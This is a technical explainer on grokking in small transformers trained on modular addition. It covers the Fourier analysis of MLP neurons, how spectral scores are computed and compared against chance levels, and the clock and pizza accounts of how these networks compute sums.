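# Fourier spectra and activation clustering of MLP neurons in grokked transformers

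## Modular addition, grokking and the neurons of a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of symbols. Its attention layers move information between positions in the sequence, and its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position separately. A neuron is a hidden unit of an MLP, and its activation is the output of its nonlinear function. When researchers train small transformers on modular arithmetic, many neurons come to respond periodically, with activations that rise and fall at a steady rate as one of the input numbers increases.

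A researcher can examine such a neuron by computing its Fourier spectrum, which divides the variation in its activation among frequencies. Another method is to sort the inputs into classes, such as all pairs with the same sum, and compare the neuron's average activation across classes. Both techniques belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count modular arithmetic among its early case studies on transformers.

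### The task

Modular addition is clock arithmetic. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun et al., 2023) gives the example that five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In general, a + b mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. With p = 113, 100 and 50 add up to 150, which leaves a remainder of 37. The possible values, 0 to p − 1, are called residues. There are p² pairs of residues, so the whole task is a finite table, with 12,769 entries for p = 113. Researchers train the network on some of the entries and test it on the others.

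In *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), each residue was a separate abstract symbol, so the network could learn about a number only from the equations containing it. Multiplying non-zero residues modulo a prime p is therefore the same task for the network as adding modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed.

### Grokking

Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on such tables with p = 97. In their most dramatic run, the operation was division and the training set was half of the table. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-out half barely changed until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. They used the name grokking for generalisation that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. They also plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition in two dimensions. The residues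 formed a circular arrangement, an early sign of the periodic structure that later work analysed.

The delay depends heavily on the share of pairs used for training and on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each update. With p = 113, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, saw no generalisation within 40,000 passes over the data when they trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs. They saw grokking between 30% and 50%, and immediate generalisation from 60% upwards. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight weight decay strengths, with p = 97. No runs grokked at 0.001 or 0.01, but all did at the settings from 0.1 to 1.0, and the time to generalise fell from about 12,700 steps to about 2,100 over that range. Only three runs grokked at 2.0, and none did at 5.0.

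Studies disagree on whether grokking requires weight decay. Nanda and colleagues got no grokking on modular addition without weight decay or some other regularisation, but the million-step run of Power and colleagues used no weight decay. Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, list eight papers that find it unnecessary and three that find it necessary, and conclude that no single mechanism explains grokking. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that the delay can occur without weight decay. Weight decay is best treated as a strong influence on whether and when a given network groks, and not as part of the definition of grokking.

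The sudden jump in test accuracy also hides slower changes. Nanda and colleagues divided their main run into three phases. The network memorises the training data until epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass over that data). The generalising mechanism then forms while test loss stays flat, until epoch 9,400. In the cleanup phase, which ends at epoch 14,000, weight decay removes the memorised solution. A neuron's spectrum at epoch 5,000 therefore reflects a mixture of two solutions.

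### The standard experimental model

Most later studies use the main network of Nanda and colleagues as a point of comparison. It has one attention layer with four heads, followed by one MLP with 512 neurons. It omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step common in larger transformers, which makes the algebra easier to follow. The modulus is 113, and the training set is a random 30% of the pairs, about 3,830 of them. Training uses full-batch AdamW with weight decay 1 for 40,000 epochs. Test accuracy climbs to nearly 100% after roughly 10,000 epochs.

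For the pair (a, b) = (100, 50), the input is the sequence of three symbols 100, 50 and an equals sign. An embedding matrix assigns each symbol a vector of 128 numbers, and the network adds another vector that marks the symbol's position. At the equals sign, each attention head takes a weighted mix of information from the two number positions (the weight that the equals sign puts on itself averages under 0.5%). Adding the heads' outputs to the vector already at that position gives a new vector x of 128 numbers, which depends on both a and b.

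The neurons come next. Neuron j takes its own weighted sum of the 128 entries of x, adds a constant, and applies ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero:

activation of neuron j = max(0, rⱼ · x + biasⱼ)

Repeating this for all 12,769 pairs fills a 113 × 113 table, the neuron's activation map. Two more matrices turn the 512 activations into 113 logits, one for each candidate answer c, and the highest logit is the prediction. A direct path also carries x around the MLP to the output, but Nanda and colleagues removed it without changing the accuracy. So the logits are approximately a single 113 × 512 matrix multiplied by the activations, and nearly all the information about the sum passes through the neurons.

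### Waves over residues

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites any list of p numbers, one for each residue, as a sum of waves that complete a whole number of cycles between 0 and p. For odd p,

f(a) = A₀ + Σ [Aₖ cos(2πka/p) + Bₖ sin(2πka/p)], with k running from 1 to (p − 1)/2.

Here A₀ is the average of f. Each Aₖ is 2/p times the sum of f(a)cos(2πka/p) over all residues a, and Bₖ is the same with sine in place of cosine. The pair (Aₖ, Bₖ) determines how strong the wave of frequency k is and where its peaks fall. The transform loses no information, since it turns 113 values into 1 + 2 × 56 = 113 coefficients.

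The 112 nonzero frequencies modulo 113 reduce to 56 because, at whole-number inputs, frequencies k and p − k give the same wave up to the sign of the sine. The cosine cos(2π(p − k)a/p) equals cos(2πa − 2πka/p), which is cos(2πka/p), while the sine changes sign. For example, a cosine with 99 cycles passes through the same 113 points as one with 14 cycles, and a sine with 99 cycles passes through the mirror image of the points for 14. Because 113 is prime, each of the 56 waves is the same wave with the residues in a different order, so no frequency is special in the task itself.

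The trained network's embedding matrix had appreciable strength at only six frequencies, whereas a list of arbitrary numbers generally has some strength at all of them. The later layers made significant use of five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues named the key frequencies. Four more runs, started from different random weights, each produced three or four key frequencies, and the sets differed from run to run.

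The transform also connects the two ways of examining a neuron. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) points out that the functions depending only on a + b, with their average subtracted, form a space of p − 1 dimensions, and that two sets of functions span it. One set consists of class indicators, each marking the pairs with a given sum, and the other consists of waves in a + b. For the part of an activation map that depends only on the sum, grouping by class and taking frequencies therefore describe the same data.

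### The trigonometric algorithm

Waves suit modular addition because angles wrap around. For an integer frequency k, each residue a can be placed on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. Adding two residues then amounts to adding their angles, and adding a multiple of p changes the angle by a whole number of turns, which leaves the point on the circle unchanged.

For the pair (100, 50), we can measure angles in 113ths of a turn. At frequency 14, the number 100 is at 44 and the number 50 is at 22. These add to 66, which is the position of 37. At frequency 35, the positions are 110 and 55, which add to 165, or 52 after subtracting a full turn, and this is again the position of 37.

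The network has no angles to add, only sines and cosines. Producing those from the inputs is easy, because the embedding is a lookup table and can hold any function of a single number. Nanda and colleagues found that the attention and MLP layers then combine them according to the standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

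The last step scores every candidate c with a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For a fixed c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the output matrix can store them, and the score is a plain weighted sum of two quantities already present in the neurons. The logit for c adds up such scores over the key frequencies. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer, and at other values of c the cosines tend to disagree. With equal weights on frequencies 14 and 35, some of the scores for (100, 50) are:

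| Candidate c | a + b − c (mod 113) | Frequency 14 | Frequency 35 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 36 | 1 | 0.712 | −0.367 | 0.345 |
| 29 | 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.008 |
| 21 | 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 1.955 |

Frequency 14 alone would get the answer right, but by a narrow margin, since candidate 29 scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1. Adding frequency 35 greatly lowers candidate 29's relative score but barely affects candidate 21's. Frequency 52 lowers candidate 21's score because its cosine is clearly negative at an offset of 16. Training rewards a wide gap between the right answer and the rest, which is a reason to combine several frequencies. In the standard model, a weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) credits this account to four earlier papers and uses it as the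 reference for checking networks trained by other learning rules.

The multiplication in the first two identities is the hard part, because matrices applied one after another can only add and rescale. In the standard model, some of the multiplying happens in attention, where a weight that depends on the inputs multiplies a vector that also depends on them. But neurons can multiply without attention. Pearce and colleagues trained a network with 24 neurons and no attention on addition modulo 67, and found the same cosines in its output.

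Their explanation is easiest to follow if squaring replaces ReLU. Suppose a neuron receives cos(wa − φ) + cos(wb − φ), for some shift φ, and squares it. Expanding the square gives a product of a wave in a and a wave in b, along with some unwanted terms. Now take five or more such neurons with shifts spaced evenly around the circle, and let each one's output weight for candidate c be cos(wc − 2φ). The unwanted terms cancel in the sum, and what remains is proportional to

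cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor does not depend on c, and with an odd modulus it is never zero, so the right answer always gets the largest score. However, this factor can come close to zero for some pairs, which is another reason several frequencies are useful to the network. With ReLU the cancellation is only approximate.

### Features and the neuron basis

This construction is difficult to study one neuron at a time because no single neuron computes cos(w(a + b)), which appears only in a weighted sum over neurons with different shifts.

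The central term, *feature*, has no settled meaning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it applied to individual neurons, directions in activation space, elements of a learned dictionary and components of circuits. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three definitions and do not firmly commit to any. For modular addition, it is enough to define a feature as a quantity, computed from the input, that the network represents in its activations. One example is the wave cos(w(a + b)) at frequency 14.

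The 512 activations for a given input are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. The neuron basis is the coordinate system in which each axis is one neuron. A distributed feature is a quantity that can be read from a combination of neurons but not from any single one. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. In the standard model, the frequency is mostly visible in individual neurons, since 433 of the 512 closely follow a single frequency, but the clean wave in a + b comes from adding up many neurons that share that frequency.

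Elhage and colleagues use a symmetry argument to explain why single neurons are worth inspecting. Applying an invertible linear transformation to the 128-number vector that an embedding produces, and the inverse just before the next weights, changes what every coordinate means but leaves the network's output unchanged. The vector's axes are therefore arbitrary, and there is no reason to expect anything of interest along them.

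With an elementwise nonlinearity, rotating the neuron axes changes what the network computes. For example, ReLU turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the point by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. Elhage and colleagues call neurons with this property a privileged basis. The nonlinearity somewhat encourages features to align with the axes during training, so it makes sense to ask what one neuron responds to.

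Elhage and colleagues stress that features often fail to align with neurons, even when there is an incentive for them to do so. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) states that if a network encodes information in subspaces that are not aligned with the neurons, analysing individual neurons will not be illuminating. A clean spectrum on one neuron therefore describes that neuron, but does not by itself show how the neuron affects the network's answers.

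Researchers measure how many neurons have a clean Fourier spectrum and how clean it is. They also use controlled comparisons to check whether the same analysis would find structure in an untrained network, or whether a rival description fits the activations equally well. Neither method can establish that the network uses the structure, so researchers also remove or replace a neuron or a frequency and record how the answers change. Mathematical theory can explain why training should favour single-frequency neurons, under assumptions that real networks only partly meet. Researchers can also test the findings outside the laboratory task by studying pretrained language models, which learned arithmetic from ordinary text.

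## How a neuron's Fourier spectrum is computed and scored

Researchers use "the spectrum of a neuron" for at least four calculations. They take the Fourier transform of the neuron's input weights, its activations over all input pairs, its average activation for each sum, or its output weights to the candidate answers. The same neuron can look perfectly periodic in one of these spectra and mixed, or even flat, in another. A percentage of "periodic" neurons therefore means little unless researchers also report which signal they transformed and which formula they used to score it.

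All four calculations use the same notion of power. With the coefficients Aₖ and Bₖ defined earlier, the power of a list of p numbers at frequency k is

P(k) = (Aₖ² + Bₖ²)/2.

The powers at frequencies 1 to (p − 1)/2 add up to the variance of the list, so dividing P(k) by their sum gives the share of the variance at frequency k.

### Four signals from one neuron

Input weights are easiest to read in a network without attention, where a neuron has one weight u(a) for each value of the first number and one weight v(b) for each value of the second. These weights form two lists of length p. *Grokking Can Be Steered* takes the Fourier transform of both lists and adds their powers at each frequency. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, sorts neurons by a score computed from the first list and finds the same split in the second.

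In a transformer, the analyst has to construct the two lists by multiplying each residue's embedding by the attention layer's matrices and then by the neuron's weights. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied transformers whose attention to each number is fixed at one half, so the lists capture the neuron's whole input except for a constant. In the standard model, the attention weights change with a and b, and the lists leave out that change.

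The activation map needs a transform in two dimensions. The analyst applies the one-dimensional transform along both axes of the p × p table, as *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) does for the hidden states of a recurrent network. Each coefficient then measures how much of the map matches the product of a wave in a and a wave in b, where either wave may be a constant. *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, a set of informal notes on the work of Nanda and colleagues, points out that their code writes out these products explicitly instead of calling a library routine. For p = 113 there are 12,769 coefficients. Apart from the constant, eight of them involve frequency k and no other:

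- cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb, which depend on one number each
- cos wa cos wb, cos wa sin wb, sin wa cos wb and sin wa sin wb, which depend on both.

For the class average over a + b, the analyst takes the mean activation over the p pairs that share a sum c,

φ(c) = (1/p) Σ f(a, c − a), with a running over all residues,

and transforms the resulting list of p means. This keeps only the part of the map that depends on the sum, which for p = 113 is 112 of the 12,768 non-constant dimensions. A neuron that computes cos w(a − b) has a perfectly periodic activation map and a completely flat class average, because each class contains every value of a − b exactly once. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, derives the same cancellation for other groups, and warns that a low score on class averages can mean that averaging removed the signal.

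If a neuron's input before the nonlinearity has the form u(a) + v(b), its average is the same for every class, because each class contains every a once and every b once. The input has this form when attention does not depend on the input, so any dependence on the sum in the neuron's class averages then comes from the nonlinearity.

The last signal is the neuron's output weights. Each neuron has p weights in the matrix that turns activations into logits, one for each candidate answer c, and the analyst takes their Fourier transform over c. The constant term does not matter, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the prediction unchanged. Nanda and colleagues transformed the weights of all neurons at once, computed the size of each frequency's coefficients across the layer, and used this layer-wide spectrum to find the key frequencies of their other networks. The output weights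 show which waves a neuron can add to the logits, but the neuron adds them only in proportion to its activation, so the weights have to be read together with the activation map.

### A neuron that squares its input

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, constructed a solution to modular addition from squaring neurons like those described earlier. With both phase shifts set to zero, such a neuron computes

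(cos wa + cos wb)² = 1 + ½ cos 2wa + ½ cos 2wb + cos w(a + b) + cos w(a − b).

A wave of amplitude A has variance A²/2. The two waves at the doubled frequency therefore contribute 0.125 each and the last two waves 0.5 each, for a total of 1.25.

The input weights are pure cosines, so 100% of their variance is at one frequency. The class average is 1 + cos w(a + b), because the other three waves average to zero within each class, and its variance is also entirely at one frequency. But only 0.5 of the neuron's total variance of 1.25, or 40%, depends on the sum. The class average has a single frequency because averaging removes the other 60%.

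The activation map gives a third score. The last two waves sum to 2 cos wa cos wb, a product at frequency k, which explains 1.0 of the 1.25, or 80%. The remaining 20% is at frequency 2k. The same neuron can therefore correctly be scored at 100%, 40% or 80%, depending on the measure.

### What ReLU does to a wave

ReLU removes the negative half of a wave, which leaves a shape that no single wave can match. For a cosine with no bias,

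ReLU(cos θ) = 1/π + ½ cos θ + (2/3π) cos 2θ − (2/15π) cos 4θ + …

Excluding the constant, about 84% of the variance is at the base frequency, 15% at twice that frequency (the second harmonic) and 0.6% at the fourth harmonic. *Image classification in frequency domain with 2SReLU* (2020) describes the same constant plus even harmonics in sampled sine waves, and *DC is all you need* (2024) finds that the power of the added frequencies falls off quickly. A bias changes the proportions. If it is 1 or more, the input never goes below zero and the wave passes through unchanged.

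Modulo p, a harmonic above (p − 1)/2 appears at a lower frequency. The second harmonic of the standard model's key frequency 14 is at 28, but the second harmonic of 35 is at 70, which appears at 113 − 70 = 43. The second harmonics of 41, 42 and 52 likewise appear at 31, 29 and 9. A neuron with its main peak at 52 and a small one at 9 may therefore be responding to only one frequency.

The network can still use these harmonics. Yip and colleagues found that their transformers use the doubled frequency to compensate for pairs (a, b) where the base frequency contributes less to the logits because cos(w(a − b)/2) is close to zero. Their modulus was 59, so the double of frequency 22, which is 44, appears in the spectrum as 59 − 44 = 15.

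Neurons usually receive waves in both numbers, a and b. For ReLU(cos wa + cos wb), we can write ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2, as Yip and colleagues do. The x/2 part contains only the original waves in a and in b, so everything that depends on both numbers comes from |x|/2. Expanding |x|/2 as above gives the right-hand column below, next to the squaring neuron.

| | (cos wa + cos wb)² | ReLU(cos wa + cos wb) |
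|---|---|---|
| Variance in single-number waves at frequency k | 0% | 74% |
| Variance in products at frequency k | 80% | 22% |
| Variance in all other terms | 20% | 4% |
| Variance that depends only on a + b | 40% | 11% |
| Share of the class average's variance at frequency k | 100% | 95% |

Here the activation map and the class average differ even more. The class average is 95% pure, but it accounts for only 11% of the neuron's variance. Most of the rest is in waves that each depend on only one input number. Yip and colleagues show that the x/2 part's contributions to the logits cancel when summed over neurons with evenly spread phases, so the strongest part of a neuron's spectrum can have almost no effect on the network's answer.

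### Five scores

Variance explained measures how well waves of a single frequency reproduce the signal:

R²(k) = 1 − Σ (f − f̂ₖ)² / Σ (f − mean of f)²,

where f̂ₖ is the best fit at frequency k and the sums run over all inputs. Yip and colleagues report this score for the strongest frequency in each neuron's input and output weights. Nanda and colleagues apply it to activation maps, fitting each one with a degree-2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of one key frequency. The best of the five fits had to explain over 85% of the variance for a neuron to count as well approximated.

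The phrase "degree-2 polynomial" is ambiguous about squares. Taken literally, it includes terms such as cos² wa, which equals (1 + cos 2wa)/2 and so adds waves at frequency 2k. The logit ablations in the same paper use 40 components for five key frequencies, or eight per frequency, which leaves the squares out. *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model* notes that the code for the neuron fits is missing, so the published notebook does not show whether those fits included the squares. For the squaring neuron, the fit explains 80% without the squares and 100% with them.

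Fourier concentration is the share of non-constant power at the strongest frequency:

C = max P(k) / Σ P(k), with k running from 1 to (p − 1)/2.

*Sparsity Moves Computation* (Smithline and Mascioli, 2026) computes this ratio from each neuron's average activation at each value of a + b modulo 113. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) uses a similar ratio that allows any grouping of the inputs, but applies it to the network's response to small changes in its weights, not to a neuron's activation.

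The inverse participation ratio (IPR), which Gromov borrowed from the physics of localised waves, takes the whole spectrum into account:

IPR = Σ |Wᵥ|⁴ / (Σ |Wᵥ|²)²,

where the Wᵥ are the Fourier coefficients of the neuron's weights. If n coefficients are equally large and the rest are zero, the IPR is 1/n. A pure wave scores ½ in the complex form of the transform, because its power is split equally between frequencies k and p − k. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, accordingly interpret an average near ½ as a sign that each neuron handles the sine and cosine of one frequency. An analyst who pools the coefficients for both input numbers would get ¼ for the same neuron.

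Swaroop compares the peak with the mean. The periodicity score is

per(w) = max |ŵₖ| / mean |ŵₖ|, with k running from 1 to p − 1,

where ŵₖ is the complex Fourier coefficient at frequency k. Because this formula uses magnitudes and not their squares, many small components lower the score more than they lower Fourier concentration. Its maximum is (p − 1)/2, so scores from networks with different moduli are not directly comparable.

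The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 when one frequency dominates. For N values in ascending order, x₁ to x_N, with sum X, the standard formula is

G = 1 − 2 Σ (xᵢ/X) · (N − i + ½)/N.

Nanda and colleagues compute the Gini coefficient for the embedding matrix and for the neurons' output weights, after combining the Fourier coefficients at each frequency into one number for the whole matrix. We can infer little about individual neurons from this. If every neuron were a pure wave but the neurons were spread evenly over all 56 frequencies, each neuron's concentration would be 1 and the layer's Gini coefficient would be 0.

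The scores can also rank signals differently. These are their values for p = 113, with the Gini coefficient computed on the powers of a single list:

| Signal | Fourier concentration | IPR | Periodicity score | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cosine | 1.00 | 0.50 | 56 | 0.98 |
| Two equally strong cosines | 0.50 | 0.25 | 28 | 0.96 |
| Square wave | 0.81 | 0.33 | 18 | 0.95 |
| White noise (average) | 0.08 | 0.02 | 2.4 | 0.49 |

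A square wave jumps between two values at a regular rate. Measured by concentration, it is much closer to a single frequency than the two-cosine signal is, but it has a lower periodicity score than that signal because its many weak harmonics raise the mean magnitude. This matters in practice because Swaroop found input weights close to square waves.

### Chance levels

Even a random list has a strongest frequency. In white noise, the powers at the 56 frequencies are independent and follow the same exponential distribution, and the expected largest share is

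(1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/56)/56 ≈ 0.08.

The expected largest share in noise is more than four times the average share of 1/56, or 0.018. Xu's uniform baseline of 2/M for M classes is the average share, about 0.02 for 97 classes. The expected largest share in noise of that length is about 0.09.

The score expected from noise also rises with the number of candidates searched. Noise has an expected share of 0.018 at a frequency fixed in advance, 0.04 at the best of five preselected frequencies, and 0.08 at the best of all 56. If an analyst picks the best of all 56 for each of 512 independent noise neurons and displays the cleanest neuron, its expected concentration is about 0.18. Noise is much less of a concern for a full activation map, because eight waves explain on average only 0.06% of the variance of a random 113 × 113 table.

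White noise is still too lenient a baseline for class averages. Sivasankar measures how many neurons in a layer share the same strongest frequency, on a scale where 1 means all of them do and 0 is roughly chance. For multiplication modulo 97, 95% of the noise samples scored below about 0.02, while 95% of 200 untrained networks scored below 0.24. Since the untrained networks had learned nothing, the architecture and the averaging must produce some of the apparent structure.

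Sivasankar proposes an explanation but has not tested it. If a neuron's activation is close to a product g(a)h(b), each Fourier coefficient of its class average is proportional to the product of the corresponding coefficients of g and h. Multiplying two uneven spectra tends to make a more uneven one. If g and h are the same random function, the expected concentration over 56 frequencies rises from 0.08 to roughly 0.2. Untrained copies of the same network, put through the same steps, are therefore a better baseline than random numbers.

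### Why counts of periodic neurons differ

Counting periodic neurons requires a cutoff on a continuous score, and the count can depend more on the cutoff than on the neurons. With a cutoff of 85% of variance explained, a layer made up entirely of ideal squaring neurons has no periodic neurons if the fit leaves out squares, but all of them are periodic if it includes squares. A neuron that computes ReLU(cos w(a + b)) just misses the same cutoff at 84%, while one that computes ReLU(cos wa + cos wb) passes at 96%, even though a much smaller part of its variance depends on a + b.

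Cutoffs on different scores are also hard to compare. Swaroop counts a neuron as structured if its periodicity score is above 7.5. For a wave with white noise added and p = 97, that cutoff corresponds to about 56% of the power at one frequency, which is far less strict than requiring 85% of the variance. Nearly all of Swaroop's neurons scored either above 7.5 or below 5, and any cutoff from 6 to 9 gave almost the same groups. When scores are spread out evenly, the full distribution is more informative than a count of neurons above a cutoff.

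Including the constant term in the total can greatly lower a neuron's score. This term is the neuron's average activation, which is usually well above zero because ReLU outputs are never negative. Including it lowers the base frequency's share in ReLU(cos θ) from 84% to 50%. For the squaring neuron's class average, 1 + cos w(a + b), the share falls from 100% to 33%, and the constant (frequency zero) becomes the strongest component.

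Frequencies k and p − k describe the same real wave, so counting them separately halves the concentration of a pure wave and can split a group of identical neurons in two. Sivasankar built an artificial layer of 512 units that all used one frequency, on a group with 72 elements. The agreement score was 0.52 instead of 1.00 because rounding errors determined which of the two equal coefficients ranked first in each unit.

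The result also depends on which frequencies the analyst allows. Nanda and colleagues compare each neuron only with the five key frequencies, so they don't count neurons that respond cleanly at other frequencies. That restriction suits a study of how the network computes its answer. Searching all 56 frequencies would find such neurons but would also raise the chance level.

A fixed cutoff can favour one analysis over another when their chance levels differ. Sivasankar scored the same class averages for multiplication modulo 97 with the answers listed in two different orders. The 95th percentile score for untrained networks was 0.24 in one order and 0.05 in the other, so scores had to rise by 0.26 and 0.45 respectively to reach a cutoff of 0.50. Sivasankar therefore repeated the comparison with each order's cutoff set the same distance above that order's untrained level.

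## Spectra measured in trained networks

The most detailed measurements come from the standard model, where Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%) each have over 85% of their variance explained by a single key frequency. This is far above the chance level for activation maps.

### Frequency groups in the standard model

Assigning each of the 433 neurons to its best-fitting frequency gives five groups, for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The k = 14 group has 44 neurons, about half of the 87 it would have in an even split.

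The groups come from activations alone, so the output weights provide a separate check. For the 44 neurons of group 14, these weights consist almost entirely of a sine and a cosine at frequency 14. The other groups show the same pattern, so neurons that respond to one frequency also contribute to the logits at that frequency.

The wave in a + b appears when the activations are added up. Nanda and colleagues weighted each neuron's activation by the strength of cos(wc) in its output weights, where w = 2πk/p as before. For frequency 14, the main terms of the resulting sum were

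44.6 cos wa cos wb − 43.6 sin wa sin wb.

The two coefficients are nearly equal and have opposite signs, as the identity for cos w(a + b) requires. There are ten such sums, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, and a single wave in a + b explains between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance of each. The unwanted terms can cancel because the phases within a group are balanced. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports the same pattern in a network without attention, and later theoretical work tries to explain it.

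Much less is known about the other 79 neurons. Nanda and colleagues left them unchanged in a test that replaced the 433 with fitted curves, but did not report whether they mix frequencies, respond to some other frequency or narrowly miss the cutoff. Waves at the five key frequencies reproduce the 113 × 512 output matrix, including the 79 neurons' columns, with an error below 0.55% of the matrix's norm (its overall size). If those 79 columns were of average size, their norm would be 39% of the matrix's norm. The 79 neurons' output weights must therefore either consist mostly of waves at the key frequencies too or be very small.

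The count of 433 comes from one network. Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis of the weighted sums for four more runs with different random seeds, and a single wave explained 92.7% to 99.3% of the variance. This supports the claim that the layer as a whole computes waves in a + b, but it does not show whether about 85% of neurons also have a single frequency in those runs.

### Clock and pizza

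Two networks can both have single-frequency neurons and still combine the inputs differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which can only add together information about the two numbers. They concluded that the first used the trigonometric algorithm described earlier, which they called the clock, and that the second used a different algorithm, which they called the pizza.

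Both algorithms start by placing a and b on a circle. The clock multiplies sines and cosines to add the two angles. The pizza takes the midpoint between the two points, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, and these lines divide the disc into slices. The midpoint's distance from the centre depends on a − b. If a and b are directly opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint is at the centre and contains no information about the sum.

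The network still has to convert half the angle, w(a + b)/2, into the full angle. Zhong and colleagues point out that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to a multiple of cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The two algorithms therefore give each candidate c a different score:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

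We can turn the two accounts into predictions about a neuron's activation map. In the purest form of the clock, attention finishes the addition, and the neuron receives a wave in a + b. In the pizza, it receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, like the ReLU neuron analysed earlier. With no bias, the predictions are:

| | Clock neuron | Pizza neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Input before ReLU | cos w(a + b) | cos wa + cos wb |
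| Activation map | Stripes along lines of constant a + b | Grid of patches, strongest where a and b are at the same point on the circle |
| Variance in single-number waves at frequency k | 0% | 74% |
| Variance in products at frequency k | 84% | 22% |
| Variance that depends only on a + b | 100% | 11% |

Both neurons have most of their variance at one frequency, so a high single-frequency score is compatible with either algorithm. The two-dimensional spectrum distinguishes the two neurons because only the pizza neuron has strong waves in a alone and in b alone.

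Zhong and colleagues based their main tests on the networks' outputs rather than on individual neurons. Distance irrelevance, which is low when the correct answer's logit depends strongly on a − b, was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. Gradient symmetricity, which measures how similarly the logits respond to small changes in the embeddings of a and b, was 99% with constant attention and 33% with ordinary attention. When they kept only one circle of the constant-attention network's embedding, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's logits and the clock formula 75%.

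"The Clock and the Pizza" also examines the neurons of a network that has no attention and adds the two embeddings directly. For one circle, 44 neurons in the first hidden layer had sizeable weights, and each responded to that circle alone. Combining their activations with the trained output weights gave almost exactly a wave at twice the angle, as the pizza algorithm requires.

Architecture does not strictly determine which algorithm a network learns. Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions and found that networks switched from the clock algorithm to the pizza algorithm as the share of constant attention rose. Wider networks needed a higher share of ordinary attention to use the clock. After several tries, they also trained a wide transformer with fully ordinary attention that used the pizza algorithm.

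### One mechanism or two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that these are different mechanisms. They argue that first-layer neurons in both kinds of transformer receive approximately

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂),

which is the pizza form with a separate phase for each number. (In deeper networks, later layers also contain products.)

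They then study all the neurons in a frequency group together. If φ₁ = φ₂ for every neuron, the group's inputs vary in two dimensions, and the points for all pairs (a, b) fill a disc. If the two phases are independent, the inputs vary in four dimensions and form a torus, the surface of a ring. A pure clock would also need only two dimensions, but its points would all lie on a circle.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, and examined one frequency group in each. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc. The result from the clock network is strong evidence against a pure clock in that group, because that network was supposed to contain one.

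They also trained hundreds of networks on 90% of the pairs and recorded where each neuron's activation peaked. The peaks concentrated near a = b for both constant and ordinary attention. A statistical distance between the two distributions of peaks, which is zero if they are identical, was at most 0.034. Both distributions were between 0.17 and 0.21 from that of a network that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of summed.

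The two kinds of transformer still differed clearly in average gradient symmetricity, although individual networks overlapped. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that a few neurons in transformers with ordinary attention contained a wave in the sum as well as the separate waves. They conclude that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity.

The standard model also looks like a mixture. Nanda and colleagues found that two of its four attention heads multiply waves, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The other two heads have opposite attention patterns and nearly identical outputs, so their products cancel and they pass on a sum. Neurons in the groups for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 should therefore receive mostly sums, as in the pizza algorithm.

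The network's outputs are closer to the clock. The clock formula explains 95% of the variance in its logits. If every frequency followed the pizza formula exactly, the clock formula could explain only about 81%. The same fit explained between 91% and 99% in five of six similar networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on larger shares of the data, but only 64% in the sixth.

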